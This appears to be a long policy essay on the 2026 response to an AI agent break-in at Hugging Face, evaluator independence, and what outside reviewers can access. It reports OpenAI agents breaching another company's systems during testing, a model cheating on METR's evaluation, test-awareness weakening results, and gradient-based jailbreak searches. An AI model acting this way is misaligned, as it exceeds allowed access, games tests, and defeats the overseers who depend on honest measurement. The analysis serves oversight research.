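| July 23 | Two members of Congress introduce the AI Kill Switch Act |
| July 24 | Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others publish a letter against banning open-weight models |
| July 28 | Employees of AI companies publish *Pacing the Frontier* |
| September 29 | President Trump and company leaders sign a voluntary accord |

Government action had started before either the break-in or the letter. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reports that the Mythos announcement in April pushed the Trump administration to act as a gatekeeper for the industry. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that by late July the administration had spent two months restricting new models. Anthropic had suspended two models for several weeks to comply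 with export controls, and OpenAI had delayed the full rollout of another. The employees acknowledged this work in their letter, which thezvi reprints in full, and proposed to build on "work already underway to monitor frontier model releases".

By July 23, five days before the letter appeared, the break-in itself had "prompted fresh calls for curbs on the technology", according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company's Systems by Mistake* (2026). Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and later said that society might need time to harden itself against new AI capabilities. Amodei used the incident as his motivating example when he called for a slower pace in September, according to Downes (2026) in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Amodei warned that a group of more capable but similarly misaligned agents could have caused catastrophic damage.

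An earlier warning, made before any accident, had achieved much less. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, cites a New York Times report that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives months before the incident to say that the company was not monitoring new models properly during tests. The executives replied that testing had to go ahead as quickly as possible, and the employees said that no new security measures followed. Private emails aren't fairly comparable to an open letter, since they put no public pressure on anyone. Still, people with inside knowledge raised a closely related danger, and apparently nothing changed until the incident.

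### Telling an incident from a letter

The AI Kill Switch Act would require large developers to be able to restrict or shut down their most powerful models on the orders of the Secretary of Homeland Security. Its sponsors, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, cited the break-in at Hugging Face as an example when they introduced the bill. But *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that the draft is dated three days before Hugging Face disclosed anything. The break-in may have helped the sponsors win attention, but they could hardly have gotten the idea from it or from a letter published on July 28.

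The bill's content also suggests that it was not written in response to the break-in. Developers would have to report certain serious events, but only if they happened outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". The break-in happened during a test, so the bill might not have required OpenAI to report it. A bill written in response would probably have required developers to report such incidents.

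Wording can also be evidence of the letter's influence. The employees wanted tools to "pace" AI research, a term the break-in alone would not have suggested. If officials later used it, they probably got it from the letter or the people behind it. State legislators did use similar wording in September, when they called on the labs to agree on a "pacing framework". But Anthropic had already argued in June that the world lacked tools for pacing AI, so the wording can't be traced to the letter alone.

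The White House accord matches the employees' July letter less closely. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) describes voluntary steps that included internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. These steps are closer to the Pause letter's call for audits than to anything the employees requested. The meeting was about Americans' fears of AI more generally, and the tech companies present were also facing local opposition to data centres. The accord came two months after the break-in and the employees' letter, and it could have had many causes.

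Researchers could learn more with a design like those in King (2018), *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas*. King explains that randomising news coverage is usually impossible, and that media outlets also influence one another by competing for readers. One alternative is to compare what people said before and after an unexpected event. OpenAI's July 21 announcement is a good candidate because, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, the public had known since July 16 that an AI agent had attacked Hugging Face but not where the agent came from. A researcher could count officials' statements about AI in the days before July 21, in the week after it, and again after July 28.

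The reaction to the incident was still growing when the letter appeared, so further growth after July 28 would be weak evidence of the letter's influence. Officials' emails, diaries and draft documents could show what they were reading, whom they were meeting and whether a proposal changed after the letter appeared. Interviews could show whether officials remember the letter.

Comparisons with other letters would also help. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement against superintelligence had over 50,000 signatories, by the AI Safety Newsletter's count, and was not a response to any single accident, so a letter can gather signatures without one. To learn whether such letters also influence governments, researchers would need to follow a number of them, including forgotten ones, because studying only famous letters will make letters look more influential than they are.

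In July, even close observers had trouble separating the effects of the letter from those of the break-in. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who forecasts AI's development, raised his estimate of the chance that the world would handle AI wisely. He said this was largely because of the letter, though he had also considered other evidence from the previous two months. Thezvi attributed more to the break-in. Before it happened, he would have called forcing the labs to slow down premature, but afterwards he thought OpenAI in particular might have to halt.

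### Whose interests the letters serve

Critics have long suspected that warnings about AI also work as advertising, because saying a product could threaten humanity makes it sound impressive. In 2023 some of them accused the Pause letter's signatories of exaggerating what language models could do. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of the AI company Inflection, instead told Axios that the letter's organisers were "virtue signaling" and had lost credibility with the developers they needed to persuade. Some signatories' commercial interests also gave reason for suspicion. Emad Mostaque ran the AI company Stability AI, and Musk founded the AI company xAI the same year.

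The interviews by Struckman and Kupiec partly answer these criticisms. Most interviewees were academics, and many worried about ordinary problems such as misinformation and careless engineering, so a commercial motive is unlikely for them. The interviews are less useful for defending the letter's text, because people signed it despite disagreeing with much of it. Later events have weakened the charge of exaggeration in one respect. The Institute warned in 2023 that developers could not reliably control their systems, and in 2026 OpenAI's models broke into another company without anyone at OpenAI noticing for several days.

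*Pacing the Frontier* is easier to criticize as self-interested. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording. A government-backed slowdown would bind a company's rivals too, and could protect whichever firm was ahead when it began. The request for tools also required no immediate sacrifice from the companies.

OpenAI and Google had also just supported a very different appeal, a July 24 letter urging the US government not to ban open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, reports that the two companies signed after the letter was first published and that Anthropic did not. According to the software developer Willison, Anthropic said a few days later that it had never advocated a ban but worried about misuse and about authoritarian governments getting ahead. A company can want both open models and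 a way to slow the most advanced research, but officials who received both letters in one week might reasonably have wondered which goal the companies would put first.

*INVESTIGATION* (Wang, 2026), an article in the student newspaper the Stanford Review, alleges that effective altruists made a "premeditated effort" to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. According to the article, effective altruists worked through a large network of political action committees, philanthropic funders, research non-profits and advocacy groups.

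All campaigns organise, and a coordinated warning can still be correct, but the allegation of coordination matters to anyone measuring influence. If a legislator hears the same concern from an open letter, a research institute and a campaign group, it looks like three independent signals. If one network is behind all of them, the legislator should count them as closer to one.

The July letter also seems to have been more than one company's project. Thezvi quotes a count by Andrew Trask, who divided the number of signatories at each company by its number of employees on LinkedIn. About 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. These small minorities included senior researchers at companies that compete fiercely. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, told Nolan that such agreement between rivals was "a warning that we really ought to pay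 attention to".

The letter's central idea also owed a good deal to safety staff. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired in the autumn, defended close work with outside experts in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's oversight committees. They wrote that one of them, Jasmine Wang, had coined the term "pacing", and that the handling of their dismissal had left former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or to work with outside organisations as they had before.

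## Who the reviewers are and who pays them

The outside experts who review AI developers' work come mostly from non-profit evaluators, commercial assessment firms, accounting firms and universities. Government institutes also test models, using public money. Most of these reviewers need something from the developers, such as a fee, free use of a model or an invitation to return, which gives them a reason to be lenient.

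### Four kinds of reviewer

The best-known evaluators of severe risks are non-profits. They include METR, which partly disagreed with Anthropic's judgement of its own models in autumn 2026; SecureBio, which works on biological risks; and Transluce, which studies how AI systems behave. Donations have helped pay for this kind of work, but Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls them "unpredictable and insufficient" for a field that needs to grow.

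The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) is a newer non-profit, and more about its funding is public. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, launched it in January 2026 to campaign for outside audits of the most advanced models, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026). AVERI is closer to a think tank than an audit firm. It published a framework for grading how much confidence an audit deserves, and it endorsed the bill that became Illinois's audit law. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI has run a pilot with Google DeepMind in which Google could not see the test prompts.

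AllMind's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* reports that at its launch AVERI had raised $7.5 million of a planned $13 million meant to fund 14 staff for two years. That is about $460,000 per employee per year, including non-salary costs. TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026) reports that AVERI accepts free use of models from frontier developers but no cash.

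AVERI's donors have interests of their own. They include the AI Underwriting Company, which stands to gain if audits become routine, and Fathom, which promotes a particular system of licensed reviewers. Some employees of AI companies also gave money. According to The Decoder, Brundage says these employees "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability. They may well want it, but employees of AI companies often own shares in their employers.

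Commercial firms charge the companies they assess. Schellman, for example, assesses technology companies' cybersecurity and sells accredited AI assurance. In *Schellman CEO*, its chief executive, Desai (2026), sees a "giant loophole" in the White House accord of September 2026 and asks who audits the AI auditors. The question is a good one, but Schellman is already accredited and would benefit if other firms had to be.

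The big accounting firms are far larger than any of the non-profits. EY has roughly 400,000 employees, although very few of them could test whether a model can build a weapon. Accountants are good at checking whether an organisation followed its own procedures and kept proper records, which is most of what a compliance review involves. In a foreword to EY's *AI assessments*, the head of an international accountancy body writes that assessments must be "more than checklists" and that professionals with the right skills and ethics should lead them. EY and the accountancy body both have an interest in that conclusion.

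Academics usually draw a university salary, so an unwelcome finding is less likely to cost them their income. They also develop methods that other reviewers can use. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) describes a set of tools for outside assessors that a team at Carnegie Mellon University built and began testing. One tool is a table of who is responsible for what at each stage of a system's life. Assessors then interview those people about whether they did their jobs, grade the process and its results against a list of best practices, and write a report that recommends improvements. All of this depends on the developer letting its staff talk to the assessors.

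### Enron and the limits of reputation

Companies usually choose and pay their own financial auditors, and most hired reviewers of AI are chosen and paid in the same way. The standard defence of this arrangement is that reviewers have reputations to protect. An auditor that signs off on false claims will lose the trust of investors and regulators, and its signature will be worthless to other clients.

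Arthur Andersen, once one of the world's five largest accounting firms, audited Enron, an American energy company that went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding large debts and overstating its profits. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for its audit and $27 million for consulting and other work. Andersen had also taken over much of Enron's internal auditing in the 1990s, so it was partly checking its own work. Enron's chief accounting officer was a former Andersen employee.

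Some people at Andersen did see problems. Carl Bass, a partner in the group that advised on difficult accounting questions, objected to several of Enron's practices. Enron complained about him, and in early 2001 Andersen took him off the account. After Enron collapsed, a jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice by destroying documents, and the firm stopped auditing public companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but the firm had already lost its business.

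Enron's fees made up less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue. The firm could easily have survived losing the client but could not survive the scandal, so concern for its reputation should have led it to stand up to Enron. But the partners who handled the account had much more to lose from a quarrel than the firm did. An AI evaluator is in an even weaker position because it may have only five or six possible clients, and losing one could shut it out of a large part of its field.

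American lawmakers responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which set up a non-profit board to decide who may audit public companies, investigate auditors and fine them. The act also restricted the other services auditors may sell to the companies they audit. It let companies keep paying their own auditors and did not make them change audit firms regularly, although three former heads of the US financial regulator had supported compulsory rotation.

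### What evaluators ask for

AI evaluators have proposed rules against some of the same conflicts. In September 2026, after several frontier developers had called for outside reviewers to work inside their companies, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories want these reviewers to control what they write. They say a reviewer's organisation should not belong to a frontier developer, do other significant business with one, or accept any payment that depends on its findings. They want developers to bring in several organisations with different expertise and let them speak directly to the board. They also ask for protection from retaliatory lawsuits and for funding that would continue after an unflattering report.

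The ban on other business would have ruled out Andersen's consulting work for Enron. But the letter allows a developer to choose its reviewer and pay a fixed fee. Enron's audit fee did not formally depend on a favourable opinion either, but reviewers mostly have to fear not being hired again.

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that AEF-1, the Forum's more detailed standard and the one held up as an example in the letter, cannot stop a developer from using future access to influence current findings. He also finds that its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that donors may have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. As an example, he imagines an evaluator who founds his organisation with money from a family charity and is then assigned to his sister's AI company. During the evaluation, she offers him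 a job at four times his salary.

Stricter rules could cover most of these cases. For instance, a standard could require evaluators to report job offers or to wait a year before joining a company they had reviewed. Future access is harder to address, because no private standard can make a developer invite a reviewer back. A developer can also end access for reasons unrelated to a reviewer's findings. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on cybersecurity policy, reported that Anthropic had paused external safety testing in early September 2026. The pause is not evidence of retaliation, but evaluators who depended on the testing would still have lost it.

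How much this matters depends on the reviewer's other work. Commenting on *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, someone from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, writes that losing official relationships with developers would be "a bummer but by no means an existential threat". Redwood has other research to do, whereas an organisation that only evaluates unreleased models would have nothing to evaluate without those relationships.

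### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on how payment affects reviewers comes from a two-year experiment in Gujarat, an industrial state in India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's environmental regulator and described it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Heavily polluting plants in Gujarat had to submit an audit every year. They chose and paid their auditors, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and sent a report to the regulator.

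The system already had strong formal safeguards. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off any auditor who filed false reports. Yet regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, well below what taking and analysing the samples should have cost, so some auditors probably skipped some of them.

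The researchers took all 473 plants that were subject to these audits in the regions around two large cities, Ahmedabad and Surat, and randomly put about half of them under new rules. The changes came as a package:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
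- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Toward the end of the second year, the colleges did the same kind of back-check at some plants still under the old rules. There, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant meeting the pollution standard. Many of the false readings were just under the legal limit, which looked less suspicious than very low readings would have.

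Under the new rules, false reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Auditors under the old rules reported pollution 0.30 standard deviations too low on average, and the new rules closed at least half of that gap. Emissions also fell. When the researchers measured pollution at the plants about six months after the last audits, it was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the group with the new rules. The dirtiest plants improved most, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for plants far over the limit.

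Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both sets of rules at once. These firms reported more truthfully where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

Because the researchers introduced the changes together, they couldn't measure how much each contributed, although they found some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped on its own. They expected the parts to depend on one another. A higher fee does little if nobody checks the work, since the auditor can keep the money and still take a bribe. Back-checks have less effect if the plant can still choose its auditor, because a reputation for leniency still brings in business. Random assignment alone won't produce good audits if the fee is too low to pay for them.

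### What carries over to AI

Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other industries, and AI differs from textile manufacturing in ways that affect each part of the package.

Random assignment works best with many clients and many auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment and 34 in the second. There are only a few frontier AI developers, and for some dangers perhaps two or three organisations could do a thorough review. Choosing at random among three evaluators would change little, and each would expect to meet the same developer again soon. But barring the developer from choosing or dismissing its reviewer would help even with a single client.

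The back-checks relied on a quantity that two teams could measure in the same way. A second evaluator could similarly rerun a test on the same version of a model to check whether the first had reported its score honestly. Neither score would show whether the test measures the danger it is meant to. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American digital rights group, notes in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* that building reliable tests remains "notoriously difficult" and that people disagree about what the key risks are. If a fund paid a bonus for accuracy, it would have to define accuracy as agreement with a second team, and both teams could be wrong.

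A finding is even harder to check when it is a judgement, such as METR's view that the risk of catastrophe from certain models was low, because nobody can test it by taking a second sample. A fund could pay another group to review the same evidence and publish any disagreement, which would at least expose careless reasoning.

The flat fee is the easiest part to copy, provided that someone other than the developer pays it. But Gujarat's auditors depended on the plants mainly for money, since they could sample a chimney with ordinary equipment. An AI reviewer also depends on the developer for access to its models, records and staff. Paying reviewers centrally would not remove that dependence unless they also had a right to access.

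The lesson that applies most directly is probably that the old safeguards were weak. Certification, rotation and the threat of being struck off are often proposed for AI auditors. Gujarat had all three, and more than a quarter of the audit readings were false.

### Other ways to choose and pay

Well before most of the current reviewers existed, Raji and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Outsider Oversight* that AI companies should not choose their own auditors. They argue that a regulator or an accreditation body should choose the auditor, or that a central fund should pay. An oversight board, modeled on the one American lawmakers created after Enron, would monitor the auditors and decide what an audit has to cover. It could also discipline auditors who break the rules, forbid auditors to sell other services to the companies they audit, and require companies to change auditors regularly.

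Under this plan, auditors would no longer need to please the developer to get their next contract, but they would depend on the regulator for work instead. A regulator that wanted a friendly relationship with the industry could assign lenient auditors, and one under political pressure could favor severe ones. Publishing the reasons for each assignment would make either bias easier to notice.

A pooled fund could leave the choice of reviewer with the developer or give it to someone else. Under Tech Policy Press' plan, frontier developers would pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, possibly in proportion to their investment in general-purpose AI. With a fixed formula, a company could not punish a reviewer by cutting its contribution to the fund. But the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, would provide the first money and bring the founding members together. The fund would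 need trustees from outside the industry, because otherwise the companies could act together to cut a reviewer's funding.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* proposes an independent body to accredit and fund reviewers. With both powers, it could check the quality of a reviewer's work before paying for more, as the Gujarat researchers did. It would also be very powerful in a small field, since a reviewer who fell out with it could lose accreditation and income together.

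Under the licensing model, the government sets safety standards and licenses private organisations to check whether AI systems meet them. *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, by Fathom, describes a competitive market in which developers volunteer for verification in exchange for a trusted label and more legal certainty. If developers choose and pay their own verifier from the licensed list, this is very close to the system that failed in Gujarat, where certified auditors competed for the plants' business. Fathom seems aware of the danger and supports pooled funding and safeguards against "shopping for lenient evaluators". The model's success probably depends more on those safeguards than on the licence.

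The table compares these arrangements, along with the donor funding on which many non-profits now rely.

| Arrangement | Who can dismiss the reviewer | What the reviewer may lose by giving bad news |
|---|---|---|
| Developer hires and pays | The developer | The next contract, and access to future models |
| Donors pay | Donors can stop funding; the developer can refuse access | Access, and sometimes donors with ties to the industry |
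| Regulator assigns | The regulator | Little, unless the regulator wants good news |
| Pooled fund pays | The fund's managers, and the developer if it still chooses | Future work, if companies control the fund or the choice |
| State licenses verification organisations | The state can withdraw the licence; the developer can go to a competitor | The client, unless the rules prevent shopping around |

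Even a reviewer free of all these pressures can be useless if its task is too narrow. In *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), CDT argues that outside assessment must meet eight conditions to be effective. Besides conflicts of interest, it warns that assessors could miss the most important ways a system creates risk, or neglect the harms that affect people most. A badly designed scheme could even protect AI companies better than it protects the public. CDT's example is a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The law seems to cover too little to have changed what employers do, and more independent auditors would not have fixed that.

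Insurers might eventually fund reviews too. The Decoder reports that they and large business customers could push developers toward audits even without a legal requirement. An insurer that has to pay for accidents loses money if a reviewer is too lenient, so it has good reason to want an accurate review. This incentive is weaker for the catastrophes that safety frameworks address, since a large enough disaster would bankrupt the insurer whatever the reviewer had found.

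### Too few independent experts

Developers can object that strict independence rules would leave almost nobody to do the reviews. The people who best understand frontier models tend to be current or former employees of the companies that build them, or to have friends and former colleagues there. An August 2026 Fortune article that supports independent verification concedes that most expertise in frontier safety is inside the companies. AVERI's own head used to work at OpenAI. The British government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, published by DSIT, also lists skills among the main problems of the AI assurance market, along with quality and access to information.

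The shortage is worse for some tasks than for others. Judging whether a model could deceive its developers takes rare knowledge of how such models work, but checking whether a company ran the tests it promised on schedule mainly takes experience in auditing. A university biologist with no connection to the industry may be better than any software engineer at judging whether a model's advice would help someone make a pathogen. A team could combine these people and include one or two former company employees, who would disclose their ties and leave the final judgement to others.

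Former employees can also be biased against a company they left, or in favour of its rivals. Bak-Coleman points out that AEF-1 requires an evaluator to disclose a competitor's ownership stake but does not expressly bar a competitor from controlling the evaluator. With so few frontier developers, an expert with no ties to the company under review may well have ties to a competitor. Using several reviewers with different backgrounds, as the AI Evaluator Forum's letter recommends, is more practical than looking for one with no ties.

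The Gujarat results are also encouraging, since the same audit firms became more truthful when the payment and checking rules changed. A field with few reviewers can therefore improve without first finding new ones. But Duflo and colleagues changed financial incentives, so their experiment is weaker evidence about how reviewers are influenced by friendship, shared beliefs or the hope of a much better-paid job at the company under review.

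More reviewers would probably enter the field if they could count on having work. The European think tank interface suggested that the EU's Code of Practice should require outside assessment by default and exempt a developer only if a four-week search finds no qualified assessor. The EU's AI Office would accredit the assessors. A shortage of assessors would then justify only a temporary exemption, whereas developers might otherwise cite it as a reason to have no rule. A developer that did not want an assessor could still set terms that no qualified one would accept, so the AI Office would have to check that the developer had made a serious offer.

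Training and professional standards take longer. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025) considers how AI assurance could become a profession. ForHumanity, a charity that provides AI audit services, has called for certified auditors who follow a code of ethics and are liable for "false assurance of compliance", according to NTIA's *Ecosystem Requirements*, a US government document from 2024. Most proposals try to reduce the harm reviewers face for reporting problems, whereas liability would penalise them for false assurances. It could also deter small non-profits, which could not afford to lose a lawsuit, and leave the work to large firms that also want to sell developers other services.

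## What reviewers are allowed to see and publish

Even a well-paid, independent reviewer has to get most of the evidence from the developer. The developer can offer anything from the product that every customer uses to access to its own records and staff.

### Five grades of access

A reviewer who has access only to the public product can send it requests and read the answers to check whether an ordinary customer could get dangerous help from it. If the model refuses or fails, however, the reviewer can't easily tell whether it lacks the ability or a safeguard blocked it.

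A reviewer needs a version of the model without safeguards to find out what it could do for someone who got past them. The developer can switch off the classifiers, separate programs that screen requests and answers, and provide a "helpful-only" model that was never trained to refuse. The developer can also share the raw chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers, which helps the reviewer tell whether the model really failed at a task or was refusing without saying so.

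A model may have dangerous abilities that don't appear in response to any request the reviewer tries. To look for them, the reviewer needs access to the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and its activations, the values it computes while working on a request. One method is fine-tuning, a short round of extra training. If a few examples bring out an ability, the model probably already had it.

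Training records help a reviewer find out where a behaviour came from, for instance whether training had rewarded it. They can also show whether the model had already seen a test's answers. OpenAI built a new test for Astra because of this worry.

Company documents and interviews with staff let a reviewer check whether the developer followed its own procedures, such as running every test it had promised and reporting bad results as well as good ones. A developer can provide both without giving the reviewer access to the model.

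### Why sending requests is not enough

Reviewers with black-box access can only send requests to a model and read its responses. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, and white-box access gives a full view. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) made the early case for giving reviewers more than black-box access. A model can receive so many different inputs that black-box reviewers have to guess which ones to try, so failing to find a problem is weak evidence that none exists.

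White-box reviewers can search more systematically by calculating gradients, which show how each small change to an input would push the model towards a chosen bad output. They make the most damaging change and repeat. This is harder with text than with images, because a word can't change by a tiny amount, but approximate methods exist. Several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from running such a search on an openly available model and trying the result on the closed ones.

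A model's internals can also provide evidence that a problem is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that may be telling users what they want to hear. A black-box reviewer can only pose as a conservative, then as a liberal, and compare the answers. A white-box reviewer can train a simple program to guess the user's politics from the model's activations. If the program fails, the model is much less likely to be adjusting its answers to the user's politics. This isn't proof, because such tools are still imperfect.

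*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is more favourable to black-box access, which it presents as the minimum for an informative audit. It points out that black-box access works on any kind of system and avoids some of the risks of deeper access. The two papers are compatible, since a minimum may not be enough. But in defending black-box access, the 2024 paper also assumed that a model's answers in an audit reflect how it would behave in practice, which now looks doubtful. In its review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) warned that the model's awareness of being tested may have weakened the results.

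When Casper and colleagues wrote, outside auditors of the leading closed models had black-box access and little background information, as far as the public knew. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR (2026) received the final model, a version without safeguards, the raw chain of thought and OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire about risk. The model cheated so often that METR couldn't get a reliable measurement from its main test, so METR judged the model's abilities partly from scores that OpenAI had shared.

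Reviewers have also worked more closely with companies. METR reports that one of its researchers spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and that another did the same at OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research. Access to weights, activations and training records appears to have expanded much less. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, January 2026) found that developers often still restricted evaluators to black-box access.

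### Days, versions and refusals

The EU's Code of Practice describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations of models with systemic risk, but reviewers usually get less. The table draws on system cards and evaluators' reports listed in miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, which an AI model compiled and miclchen spot-checked.

| Model and release date | Outside tester | Time for testing |
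|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
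| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

GPT-5 is the only listed model that may have met the European standard. METR received a first version four weeks before release, but it is unclear whether its access lasted until then. The list leaves out the many models with no published testing period, so it may not be typical of the industry.

Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators given three weeks or less can run existing tests but usually can't design new ones or repeat those that went wrong. Apollo Research had this problem with Claude Opus 4.6. It received a first version on January 24 and a second two days later, before the model's release on February 5. Apollo expected to need a significant amount of time to develop the necessary experiments, and declined to give a formal assessment.

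Testers also often work on a checkpoint, a snapshot of the model from before the developer finished it. METR had an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5, and the UK institute had an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The developer may change the model considerably after handing over a checkpoint, so starting earlier to allow a longer test can mean testing a model less like the final product. If the developer gave reviewers both an early version and the final one, they could do the slow work on the first and repeat the most important tests on the second.

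Even a long test before release can come too late for risks from using the model inside the company. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was available internally for at least six weeks before the company announced it.

The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in shows what a developer may refuse. In July 2026 METR listed what outsiders would need to explain such an incident. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that the list included running every model involved, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff and searching the training data for similar behaviour. METR also wanted experiments that remove parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes.

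OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research investigate, first for two days on its premises and then on two further visits. But the investigators had to keep to seven questions about one week in July, and they could not query the model that had done most of the damage. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted that model after the incident and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators could therefore read what the agents had done, but not test what that model would have done in slightly different circumstances.

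### Why developers hold back

Anyone who obtains a model's weights can run it without paying the developer and can train its safeguards away. Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers in February 2023, and the weights soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Black-box access is less risky, but it still carries some risk of theft through distillation, which means asking a model a huge number of questions and training a copy on the answers. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have distilled OpenAI's models.

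Developers also want to protect trade secrets. An evaluator who can see the probability that a model gives to each possible next word may be able to work out the model's size and parts of its design. An evaluator who works with several developers could also carry know-how from one to another. Casper and colleagues reply that employees may be the greater danger, since AI companies regularly try to hire one another's researchers.

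Some information is dangerous no matter who has it. Test transcripts may contain details about pathogens or ways around safeguards, and a malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack. Attackers also target evaluators. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys, which worked only for public models, and had later probed its systems for weaknesses. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

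Even so, developers need not limit reviewers to the public product. Casper and colleagues suggest that reviewers could send their analysis programs to the developer's servers, run them on the model there and receive only the results, so the weights would stay on those servers. Reviewers could first develop the programs on a mock model containing no secrets. Some results would still let a clever reviewer reconstruct the weights, so someone would have to settle disputes over particular requests.

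Reviewers who need more freedom could work in a secure room at the company. The International Atomic Energy Agency already sends more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries into nuclear facilities. Charnock and colleagues suggest adding escorts, personnel screening and accounts that expire automatically. They also discuss secure enclaves, protected hardware that lets reviewers analyse a model without exposing it, but these still handle very large computations poorly.

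Confidentiality terms are cheaper, and evaluators already use them. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of secrecy and gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda". Only researchers evaluating a model can see its answers. Under the rules, METR's staff may publicly criticise a specific gap in a company's safety framework, but outside official statements they should avoid sweeping claims, such as that no company's model can yet do a certain task. The public therefore hears less from some of the people who know most about these models.

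Developers can also give reviewers more access as the stakes rise. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels. Black-box access with basic information might be enough for a minor update, while a large jump in ability would call for grey-box access and more detailed documents. White-box access would be for the biggest advances or for when the decision to release depends on the review.

### The RUSI framework

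In May 2026 the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, published *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a plan for making such access secure. It draws on three workshops and the views of 39 experts, including staff of frontier developers. Google supported the project. The framework covers private evaluators of closed models but not government regulators.

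Hurel and colleagues adopt Charnock's three levels but divide access more finely, into seven types, separating, for example, reading a model's internals from changing them. They consider seven security risks: theft of the model, reconstruction of how the developer made it, tampering, bypassing of safeguards, accidental leaks, stolen login details, and access that continues after a review has ended. In a matrix, they rate how much each type of access contributes to each risk. "High" means an attack would be much harder without that access, "medium" means the access makes the attack meaningfully easier, and "low" means it helps only indirectly. The table gives some of the ratings, with a dash where the matrix lists no risk.

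| What the reviewer can do | Theft of the model | Tampering | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send requests and read answers | Medium | – | High | Low |
| Read the internals | High | – | Medium | High |
| Change the internals | Medium | High | High | Medium |
| See training data | – | Medium | Low | High |
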